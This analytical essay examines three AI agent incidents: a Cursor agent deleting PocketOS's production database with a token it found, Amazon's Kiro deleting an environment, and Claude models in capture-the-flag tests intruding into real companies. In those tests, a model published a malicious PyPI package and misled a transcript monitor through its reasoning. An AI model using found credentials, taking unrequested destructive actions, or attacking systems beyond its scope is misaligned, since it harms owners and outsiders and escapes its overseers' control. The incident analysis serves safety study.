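On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further. The agent tried to fix the problem itself, instead of stopping to report it, by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for the storage where a service keeps its data.

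The agent needed a credential to do that. It searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services, and he says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used the token in a single web request that identified the volume holding the production database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

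Railway's backups of the volume seemed to disappear with it. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

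Several press accounts differ from Crane's on how the agent got access to production. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure with production-level access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. Crane says that the agent was given a task in the test environment and found the token itself. Railway's public statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, also says that the agent found the token, which was stored on the user's machine. The press accounts are right only in the sense that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

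Crane and Railway disagree about why the token had so much access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that each is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

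### What Railway recovered

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy.

Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes Crane as saying that Cooper got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also says it took 30 minutes, but counts from when his team connected with Crane. The rental firms had faced about two days of disruption by the time the data was restored.

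Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* mentions only "a more recent backup". None of the three gives the time of the last restored record, so a small gap is possible. Many early reports described the loss of three months of bookings, but that loss was temporary. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry dated 27 April in its AI incident register, still lists significant data loss.

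Railway explains that it keeps "disaster backups" off site for every customer, in case of a hardware failure or a natural disaster. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. That is hard to reconcile with what other customers were told. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, antjanlaban (2026) asked on Railway's help forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, for any surviving copy of a production volume. This user had deleted it by mistake with the same kind of request the PocketOS agent sent. A Railway employee answered that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Another customer, umvision, asked about lost client data in *Data Loss* and got the reply that Railway keeps no copies beyond the backups made with its backup feature.

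Perhaps the off-site copies existed all along, but the support staff did not know about them or could not use them to restore just one customer's data. Either way, a customer who believed the forum's answer would have stopped trying to recover the data. Replit's agent was wrong about what the company could restore, and people at Railway may have made the same mistake.

### Who blamed whom

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying production systems, and he listed earlier cases in which its agents had run destructive commands against explicit instructions. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. He added that Railway had promoted a server for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before. He left the question of whether Anthropic was responsible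 to a later article. He believed he had done what the vendors recommend by buying the most capable model and writing safety rules into the project.

Railway accepted part of the blame. In his statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which called an old endpoint (an address where Railway's system accepts requests from programs) that lacked the company's delay on deletions. Before the accident, Railway's dashboard, which customers use in a browser, already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, and an earlier post by Abdelwahab shows the code for delayed deletion.

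Cursor and Anthropic do not seem to have given their own accounts of the accident in the days after it. ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes the user responsible for reviewing commands, but Claude Code is a different product from Cursor.

Many programmers blamed Crane. On Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers, one of them listed PocketOS's mistakes: it had left a production token on a development machine without knowing what the token could do, had no recent backup with another provider, and did not know that deleting a volume deleted the backups. Others were angrier about the tone of Crane's post, which blames everyone except PocketOS. Crane answered that he had followed Cursor's rules, thought he had protected his keys, and had trusted the backups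 of a widely used company. A few commenters took his side on Cursor, arguing that customers have to rely on a vendor's safety claims at some point.

Much of the blame could shift to Cursor if the agent was in plan mode when it deleted the volume. In a post quoted in the same discussion, Crane says that it was in plan mode and "wasn't autonomous". Cursor markets this mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan, so a deletion would mean that the limit either failed or had only ever been an instruction in the prompt. In his main account, Crane mentions a plan mode bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, but he does not say that his own agent was in that mode. One commenter accuses him of lying about it. A session log could settle the matter, but Crane's account does not include one.

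The public registers of AI incidents had to assign roles despite these gaps. The AI Incident Database lists Crane as a deployer and Anthropic as the developer. In the OECD register, an AI-generated summary gives the agent's "autonomous decision" as the reason for the label.

### Testing each link

The table applies the counterfactual test to the PocketOS accident, one change at a time.

| Change | Likely result on 24 April | Who could have made it |
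|---|---|---|
| The credentials match | No deletion that day, though another obstacle could trigger one later | PocketOS |
| The model stops and asks | No deletion | Anthropic, partly Cursor |
| Cursor blocks the request | No deletion | Cursor |
| Cursor asks a person to approve the request | No deletion if the person reads and understands it | Cursor, PocketOS |
| The agent cannot read the token | Railway rejects the request | PocketOS |
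| The token can only manage domains | Railway rejects the request | Railway |
| Railway asks for confirmation | Unclear, since the agent might confirm | Railway |
| Railway delays the deletion by 48 hours | An interruption, then a simple undo | Railway |
| A recent backup exists elsewhere | An outage, then a restore | PocketOS, Railway |

Most of these changes would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse, so the model's action was one of many causes of the accident.

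A narrower token might not have helped. The account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there. He mentions granular permissions only for a separate system for outside applications. Crane needed to manage the domains of live services, so even the narrowest suitable token would probably have covered the production environment, including its database. A token for staging alone would have protected a volume that belonged only to production, but some commenters think the two environments shared the volume, and Crane does not say whether they did. His complaint that he could not limit a token to managing domains may therefore be fair, even though he was wrong that tokens had no limits at all.

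Programmers on Hacker News also doubted Crane's demand for a confirmation step. The agent used an interface meant for programs, where nobody is present to type "DELETE", so an agent trying to delete a volume could simply send a second request to confirm. One commenter had built a version that might do better. The first request only returns a list of what would be deleted and a one-time code, which the second request must include. A model that saw the production database on that list might have stopped, but nobody has tested this on the PocketOS task. Crane himself proposed a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for instance by text message or email, which would work as long as the agent could not read the messages. Delaying deletion is simpler, because it protects the data whether or not the agent understands what it is deleting.

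People evidently make this kind of mistake too. Antjanlaban's message doesn't mention an agent. The user had two conflicting volumes, decided to delete one and picked the wrong one. Railway's interface was dangerous for people as well, and this case is a real precedent for critics who say the accident had nothing to do with AI.

But antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and had the authority to do so. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and it used a key it had found in an unrelated file. A human contractor who did that would have to explain it, even if the volume had turned out to hold only test data. One human accident also doesn't show how often people and agents make such mistakes. Without figures for both, nobody can say whether a typical engineer in the agent's place would have deleted the database.

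The deletion also counts as an alignment failure, because it plainly went against Crane's intentions and the agent could have stopped to ask, since Crane reported nothing to suggest that the task forced it to continue. This does not reduce what PocketOS and Railway contributed. We cannot tell from one accident whether Opus 4.6 would usually have stopped.

### What the agent's confession is worth

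Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply opened with a rule against guessing, written in capitals and containing a swear word. According to the reply, the agent had guessed, run a destructive action without being asked, and violated every principle it was given. Crane and many headlines presented this as a confession. Replit's agent had produced a similar text claiming that it had "panicked".

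Such a reply is generated text like any other output. The model can report accurately what it did, because the earlier tool calls are still in its prompt. The prompt includes its reasons only if it wrote them down at the time. Otherwise it produces an explanation that fits the record, much as a different model could if given the same transcript. An upset user who demands an explanation will tend to get an apology, because training rewards models for responses that people find suitable. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the agent's tone to the obsequiousness that coding agents share with consumer chatbots.

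Some commenters on Hacker News objected that current models write out their reasoning before they act and can reread it later if the harness keeps it. That reasoning would be better evidence than an answer written afterwards, but Crane's post does not include any. Even reasoning written at the time can leave out what drove a decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

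Another objection was that people also explain their own motives unreliably. One commenter cited experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. These patients confidently gave reasons for their actions even when the half of the brain that controls speech had no information about the real cause. The comparison is a reason to check human explanations too, but it does not make the agent's explanation more reliable.

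Some statements in the PocketOS reply deserve more trust than others. Other evidence confirms that the agent deleted a volume, and Railway, which published the request, agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, so the reply adds little on these points.

Crane says that the wording of the rule the agent quoted in its reply is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. The quoted rule forbids destructive "git commands", which are commands for the system that stores versions of a program's code. Deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command, so the agent did not break that rule as written. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule names, which is reasonable, but Crane's claim that it ignored explicit safety rules is still somewhat stronger than the quotation supports.

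The most important statement in the agent's reply is that it guessed deleting a staging volume would affect staging only, and nobody can check this. If it did guess this, it was mistaken about which data it was deleting. If not, it may have had no view about the environment at all, or may have had some sign that the volume was in production and gone ahead. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to fix the model, because clearer labels on volumes would help with a mistaken belief but might do nothing for a model that never checks. Futurism warned early on that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. Investigators would learn more by running the same task many times, with the volume labelled and unlabelled, and counting the deletions.

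The agent's conduct can be faulted without relying on its confession. Even if it believed the volume held test data, nobody had asked it to delete the volume or given it the token for that purpose.

### After the repairs

Within days, Railway changed its interface so that deletions made through it take effect only after 48 hours. The delay was still in place in August 2026, when the user meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway reported deletions as successful but kept the volumes in the list. Railway had queued the deletions and emailed a link for undoing them. The user had misread this and kept repeating the command. An agent could easily do the same, but the owner would still have those two days to recover the data.

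The delay does not cover every way of losing data. On 7 May 2026, less than two weeks after the PocketOS accident, the user muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, accidentally replaced a production volume and asked whether Railway had a copy. The user was told that backups are optional and that the 48-hour delay applies to deleted volumes, not wiped ones. This user did not mention an agent either. Railway now also documents a recovery option that keeps its archive in a separate storage area. Customers who have switched it on can restore one common type of database to almost any moment in the past seven days.

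Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that coding agents "keep wiping production databases". He was announcing a new version of Prisma, a tool that programs use to work with databases, so he had a product to promote, and his claim does not establish how common such accidents are. His remedy is to leave the reset command out of the new version, so that an agent cannot reset a database with a single Prisma instruction. The agent could still look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it sent its request straight to Railway.

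Purpose-built agents do not remove the problem either. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own assistant, which holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. In the Hacker News discussion, a customer described asking that assistant to enlarge a database volume. It replied that it had resized the volume and that the changes were ready to deploy. According to the customer, the data then disappeared and the new volume was in the United States instead of Europe. The story is unconfirmed. If it is accurate, a customer who trusted the assistant's description of the change as a resize had no reason to reject it at the review step.

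## The Amazon Kiro outage that Amazon called user error

After the PocketOS deletion, the customer and its suppliers could blame one another. In an accident four months earlier, Amazon held most of these roles itself. It makes the coding agent Kiro, runs the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) and employs the engineers who were using Kiro there when a service failed in December 2025. Amazon blamed the failure on "user error" and argued that any tool could have caused it. Some of Crane's critics made much the same argument about PocketOS.

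### Two accounts of one interruption

The Financial Times reported the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for their changes, which AWS would normally require.

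Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer asked about the interruption. Amazon traced the problem to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

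In both accounts, Cost Explorer failed in December, an engineer was using Kiro, and the engineer had more access than intended. The accounts differ in how serious they make the event sound. Amazon calls it brief but gives no duration. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon also said that the region was one of two in mainland China, so "one of 39" understates the effect on customers there. Still, those customers' own applications kept working, though they could not see their bills for some hours.

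The disputes are over the cause and a second incident. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. According to Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Amazon first answered, "In both instances, this was user error", and added that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its later public statement called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These answers are compatible if something went wrong with Q Developer, but only in an internal system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS. Someone who read only the public statement would probably conclude that there had been no second incident.

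### What the public record leaves open

Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out. AWS staff wrote an internal report on the outage, but the company has not published it. AWS publishes summaries of its major outages, but its list had no entry for the December event as of July 2026.

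The most important missing detail is what the engineer told Kiro to do. If the instruction was to rebuild the environment, Kiro carried out a person's decision, but if it was to fix a fault, Kiro chose the deletion itself, as the newspaper's sources say. Deleting and rebuilding is a common way to repair a test environment, where an interruption does little harm. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished. Kiro may therefore have used a command that would have been reasonable in a test environment.

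It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but the engineer may have approved the deletion when prompted or may have switched the prompts off. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in the outages, engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests, but does not prove, that nobody reviewed the individual commands.

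Amazon also has not said who misconfigured the role. "User error" suggests it was the engineer using Kiro, but an engineer whose permissions were "broader than expected" may not have chosen them. If an administrator set up the role months earlier, "user error" includes a mistake by someone who wasn't using Kiro that day. The engineer's mistake would then be trusting the agent with access that neither of them was supposed to have.

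These gaps make it impossible to classify the event with confidence. The PocketOS agent searched for a key and used it for something nobody had requested, which counted as an alignment failure. No published account describes Kiro searching for extra access. It apparently used the access it was given, and Amazon has not released the instruction that would show whether it went against the engineer's intentions.

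### Could any tool or person have done it?

An earlier outage offers good support for Amazon's argument. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes a failure in its load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers. A developer mistakenly ran a maintenance process on production data and deleted part of it without noticing. AWS needed almost a day to return the service to normal. The developer was one of very few people with access to that data, and AWS had wrongly made their access permanent instead of requiring approval each time. Afterwards AWS restored the approval step, which it said would have prevented the deletion.

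The 2012 outage closely resembles the Kiro case, though it involved no AI. Both involved a deletion in production, access that was too wide and an approval step added afterwards. In February 2017, a member of the team that runs S3, Amazon's storage service, mistyped one input to a command and removed far more servers than intended. The mistake disrupted storage in Northern Virginia for over four hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). The 2012 and 2017 outages both did much more damage than the loss of Cost Explorer in the Kiro case. AWS traced another large outage, in October 2025, to a timing fault in the ordinary automation that manages its network addresses.

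By the counterfactual test, the overbroad role and Kiro's choice of command both caused the outage. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have run the same command, and that a narrower role, following the principle of least privilege, would have blocked it from either of them. But the role allowed thousands of other commands, and if Kiro had proposed a smaller repair, Cost Explorer would have stayed up with the role unchanged. "Not AI" therefore does not follow, because the role was only a latent condition and the deletion was the active failure.

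According to a newsletter on longform.social, an ordinary developer tool with the same permissions would have waited for a person to type a command, whereas Kiro decided what the command should be. That contrast doesn't hold for every tool, because a script can also delete things without anyone typing the command at the time. But a programmer wrote the script's commands beforehand, and a colleague could have read them. An agent writes its commands during the job, so a reviewer can only read them if the harness stops and shows them.

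Amazon could reply that "user error" means engineers are responsible for whatever their tools do with their permissions, as a driver is responsible for a car on cruise control. That is a reasonable workplace rule, but it leaves open whether the tool also made a mistake, which Amazon would need to know to improve the tool.

AWS explained its earlier outages more fully. In its 2012 summary, it identified both the developer's mistake and the access setting as causes. In its 2017 summary, it reported the mistyped input and also said that the tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". AWS then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. Neither summary uses the phrase "user error" or treats one cause as a reason to dismiss the other.

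Amazon's remedy for the Kiro outage suggests that the role's permissions were not the only cause. If they had been, narrowing the role would have been enough, but Amazon went further and made peer review mandatory for production access. Critics can fairly point out that peer review is only useful if the choice of action matters. The requirement does not show that Kiro chooses worse than people do, since AWS added a similar approval step in 2012 after a purely human mistake. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the new safeguards also included training staff to use AI tools, which is an odd response if the involvement of AI was only a coincidence.

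How much the review helps depends on what the reviewer sees. "Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague reads each change, or that a colleague agrees to let an engineer into production for an afternoon. In the second case, the colleague can predict fairly well what a human engineer will do, because the engineer can explain the plan, but an agent may decide to delete something an hour after the colleague has agreed.

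### The number of commands

Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It published no error rates for agents or engineers, so outsiders cannot check this. Even if agents make no more mistakes per command than engineers do, they may still cause more accidents because they can issue many more commands.

An example with invented figures illustrates the size of the effect. An engineer runs 2,500 commands a year in production, about ten per working day, and one command in 10,000 is a destructive mistake. If each command carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one such mistake in *n* commands is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table compares the engineer with an agent that runs 50,000 commands a year.

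| Invented case | Mistakes per command | Commands a year | Expected mistakes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.25 | about 22% |
| Equally careful agent | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 | over 99% |
| Agent ten times as careful | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 | about 39% |
| Agent twenty times as careful | 1 in 200,000 | 50,000 | 0.25 | about 22% |

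With these figures, an engineer with an overbroad role would take four years on average to make the first destructive mistake, and an equally careful agent would take about ten weeks. "Any tool could have done it" is true of each single command in both cases, but a company might go years without damage from the role if an engineer has it, and only a few weeks if the agent does.

But volume adds risk only when agents increase the total number of commands, or when their commands skip checks that the engineers' commands went through. If the agent replaces twenty engineers who ran 2,500 commands each, the company still runs 50,000 commands and should expect the same five mistakes. The Financial Times's account of the missing approval is consistent with skipped checks, but nobody outside Amazon has the figures to judge whether the total rose. The assumption that mistakes are independent is also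 doubtful, since copies of one model may all misread the same situation. Mistakes would then cluster, with more quiet years and some very bad ones.

Volume also makes review harder. Fifty thousand commands a year is about 200 per working day, enough to cause approval fatigue in anyone checking them all. Amazon staff have found a partial solution. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro and has completed thousands of runs. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines, and 96.9 percent of its tool calls only read information. If that share applied to the invented agent, about 1,550 commands a year would remain to be checked, or roughly six per working day, which a person could read properly. An agent that repairs or deploys software would have a larger share of risky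 commands, though, because its job is to change things.

Somarouthu's post is partly an advertisement for Kiro, but the design it describes is sensible and gives some support to both sides of the argument. The team restricts access, which addresses the cause Amazon emphasised in February. It also has an engineer read the agent's findings and decide what to do.

### Who gains from which label

Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and, according to Engadget, wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. A finding that Kiro had made a bad decision could put off customers and give reluctant employees an argument against using it. Amazon instead blamed "misconfigured access controls," a setting that each customer can correct. But Amazon also sells access control, so admitting that it got its own wrong is mildly embarrassing, which makes that part of the statement more believable.

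Amazon blamed user error again in March 2026, after several outages of its shopping website. It said that only one of them involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon said the cause was user error and "unrelated to AI". Here the AI only produced text and a person acted on it, so "user error" describes the last step better than it does in the Kiro case. The wrong advice still contributed, unless the engineer would have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference to AI before a staff meeting to discuss the incidents. Whoever removed it may have been correcting an early guess or protecting a product, and the published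 reports do not show which.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of defending its AI's reputation at the expense of its engineers. Critics see this as part of a wider habit of blaming the nearest human. Quinn could not recall AWS publishing a similar rebuttal over a routine outage. His comparison is fair, but he runs a consultancy that helps companies cut their AWS bills and writes a newsletter that makes fun of AWS. He also says Kiro tore down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation, an AWS service for building systems from templates. He gives no source for this, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention it.

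Other companies profit when the AI is blamed instead of the user. Hyrax (2026) ended a post about the dangers of agents like Kiro by announcing that its own product was available. TechTarget's article cites a survey by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code. Of the 1,100 developers surveyed, 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. The Financial Times's anonymous sources may have had motives too, since some AWS employees already disliked the pressure to use AI tools. But without them, the public would not have heard that Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment.

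## Claude in test environments left open to the internet

Amazon has not said what its engineer asked Kiro to do. Anthropic has published far more about a series of intrusions by its Claude models in 2026, including what the models were told in their prompts, extracts from their reasoning, and the transcript of the case that worries it most. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up, but by September it had also found serious faults in the models.

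The models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an Israeli security company. In these security tests, the participant must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic runs such tests before it releases a model to learn how much the model could help an attacker. It therefore switches off the classifiers that block hacking in its products, but leaves the model's ordinary safety training in place.

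On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude entered the real systems of three organisations in six runs. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

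### What the prompt said and left out

The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about it until July. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Nobody was watching closely enough to step in, although each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

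The open connection made harm to outsiders possible. The false statement gave Claude a reason to treat whatever it found as part of the simulation, and the instructions set no limits that ruled out unfamiliar systems.

Some of the exercises had also become impossible. One practice target shut down on schedule after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. In another exercise, the model accidentally cut off its own target. Anthropic has since warned its testing partners that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline, which makes them more likely to go beyond the exercise.

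### The intrusions

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, but a real company had almost the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the practice target without finding the user's name, then came across the real company's website and attacked it. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account. The July report mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion. The model attacked the same company in four runs. In all four, it recognised at some point that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

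Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dropped the objection because it came to believe the environment was simulated. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, though the certificates were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as another sign of a simulation.

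Mythos 5 spent most of the session trying to open an account on PyPI, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the scanning systems as scripted parts of the exercise.

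The third model, an internal research model that Anthropic has not named, lost its target in the 24-hour shutdown. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that this was a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then searched for other targets, assumed that neighbouring machines belonged to rival contestants, and broke into one company's systems. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

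In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target, realised this, and tried to end the task with a command. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session. Between these attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

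### How far a false belief excuses the model

Suppose the shop's developer connects the refund agent to the live payment system but mistakenly tells it that the system is a test copy. The agent refunds 5,000 euros to see whether the system accepts large amounts. That would have been harmless in a real test copy, and perhaps useful, so the mistake is the developer's. But if the bank then confirms that a real person has received the money, the agent has evidence that the developer was wrong. If it keeps making payments after that, the developer's mistake no longer fully explains its behaviour.

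Of the Claude cases, the one involving Opus 4.7 is the least explained by the false statement. That model wrote that it had found a real website with real users, so it was not acting on a belief that the site was simulated. Because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name, the model wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. People contributed to this mistake by choosing a name that a real company used and by not saying which systems were in scope. But Opus 4.7 almost never asked whether it had permission. When Anthropic later stopped the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

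The false statement explains more about Mythos 5, though that model's first conclusion, that it was in a simulation, was defensible. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence that a system is real. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations, and a model that concludes it is in one is usually right.

The defence gets weaker as the run goes on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in about 88 percent of answers shortly after settling on its plan, in about 15 percent some 200 actions later, and in almost none by the time it published the package. If it had simply taken its belief from the prompt, one would expect its doubts to have grown as the evidence built up. The harness twice replaced the earlier transcript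 with a summary, and the answers shifted each time, so the summaries may account for part of the pattern, but most of the fall came before the first summary.

Another of Anthropic's comparisons is less convincing than it looks. The company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent as real. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of biased reasoning, but the copies had not read the false statement that Anthropic put in the original prompt, so some of the gap comes from that statement. The copies also had to say whether the evidence was real, whereas the model in the original run often did not address the question.

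Mythos 5 should also have allowed for the possibility that it was wrong. When Anthropic asked it for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent and argued that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful. A 5 percent chance of attacking strangers is far too great a risk to take for a practice flag.

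"Belief" may be a misleading word here. As with the PocketOS agent's confession, what a model writes may not match what drives its actions, and Anthropic now admits that in July it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested they were real. The tool sometimes invents things, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

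The claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions.

### Replaying the runs

Anthropic also tested whether the models would have stopped if their beliefs had been true. It cut each transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the same model continue from there many times. The table shows the results most relevant to the models' beliefs.

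| Model and point in the run | Change | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to settle on its plan | None | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays |
| The same | Signs that the network was real | Still about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% |
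| Mythos 5, near a harmful action | A reminder of the exercise's limits, immediately before | Stopped in 90% |
| The same | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| The same | Its reasoning begins with a statement that the situation is real | Stopped in 100% |
| Research model, after its target shut down | Permission to give up without penalty | Gave up in 100% |
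| Opus 4.7, at the real company's site | None | Engaged with the site in about 69% |
| The same | A record showing an established business | About 67% |
| The same | A notice on the site forbidding access | About 23%, mostly only reading |
| The same | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The false belief was a real cause of what two of the models did. Plainly telling Mythos 5 the truth kept it from uploading its package by the original route, and the research model always stopped when its reasoning started from the truth. The people running the exercise could have told the models the truth with almost no effort.

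When Mythos 5 saw weaker signs of a real network just before it settled on its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted outside the sandbox as often as before. This is hard to explain if the model went ahead only because it was sure that nothing was real. It apparently would not stop until it was certain that the target was real, although it had needed much less certainty to start.

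Proof that the company was real barely changed Opus 4.7's activity, but a notice forbidding access cut it by two thirds. Removing the false statement about the internet might therefore have done little to protect the company the model attacked, while a list of permitted targets would probably have helped a great deal.

In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The replays give this some support, but the reminder lost more than half its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, and the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. However, Anthropic inserted the reminder after the model had chosen a plan, and a limit in the opening prompt might have kept it from choosing that plan.

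The research model deserves much less credit for stopping than it received in July, because it stopped in the original run but in only 5.5 percent of the replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two times in three. If the replays instead reflect a settled tendency to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Anthropic also used Claude models to simulate the computer systems and grade many of the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages.

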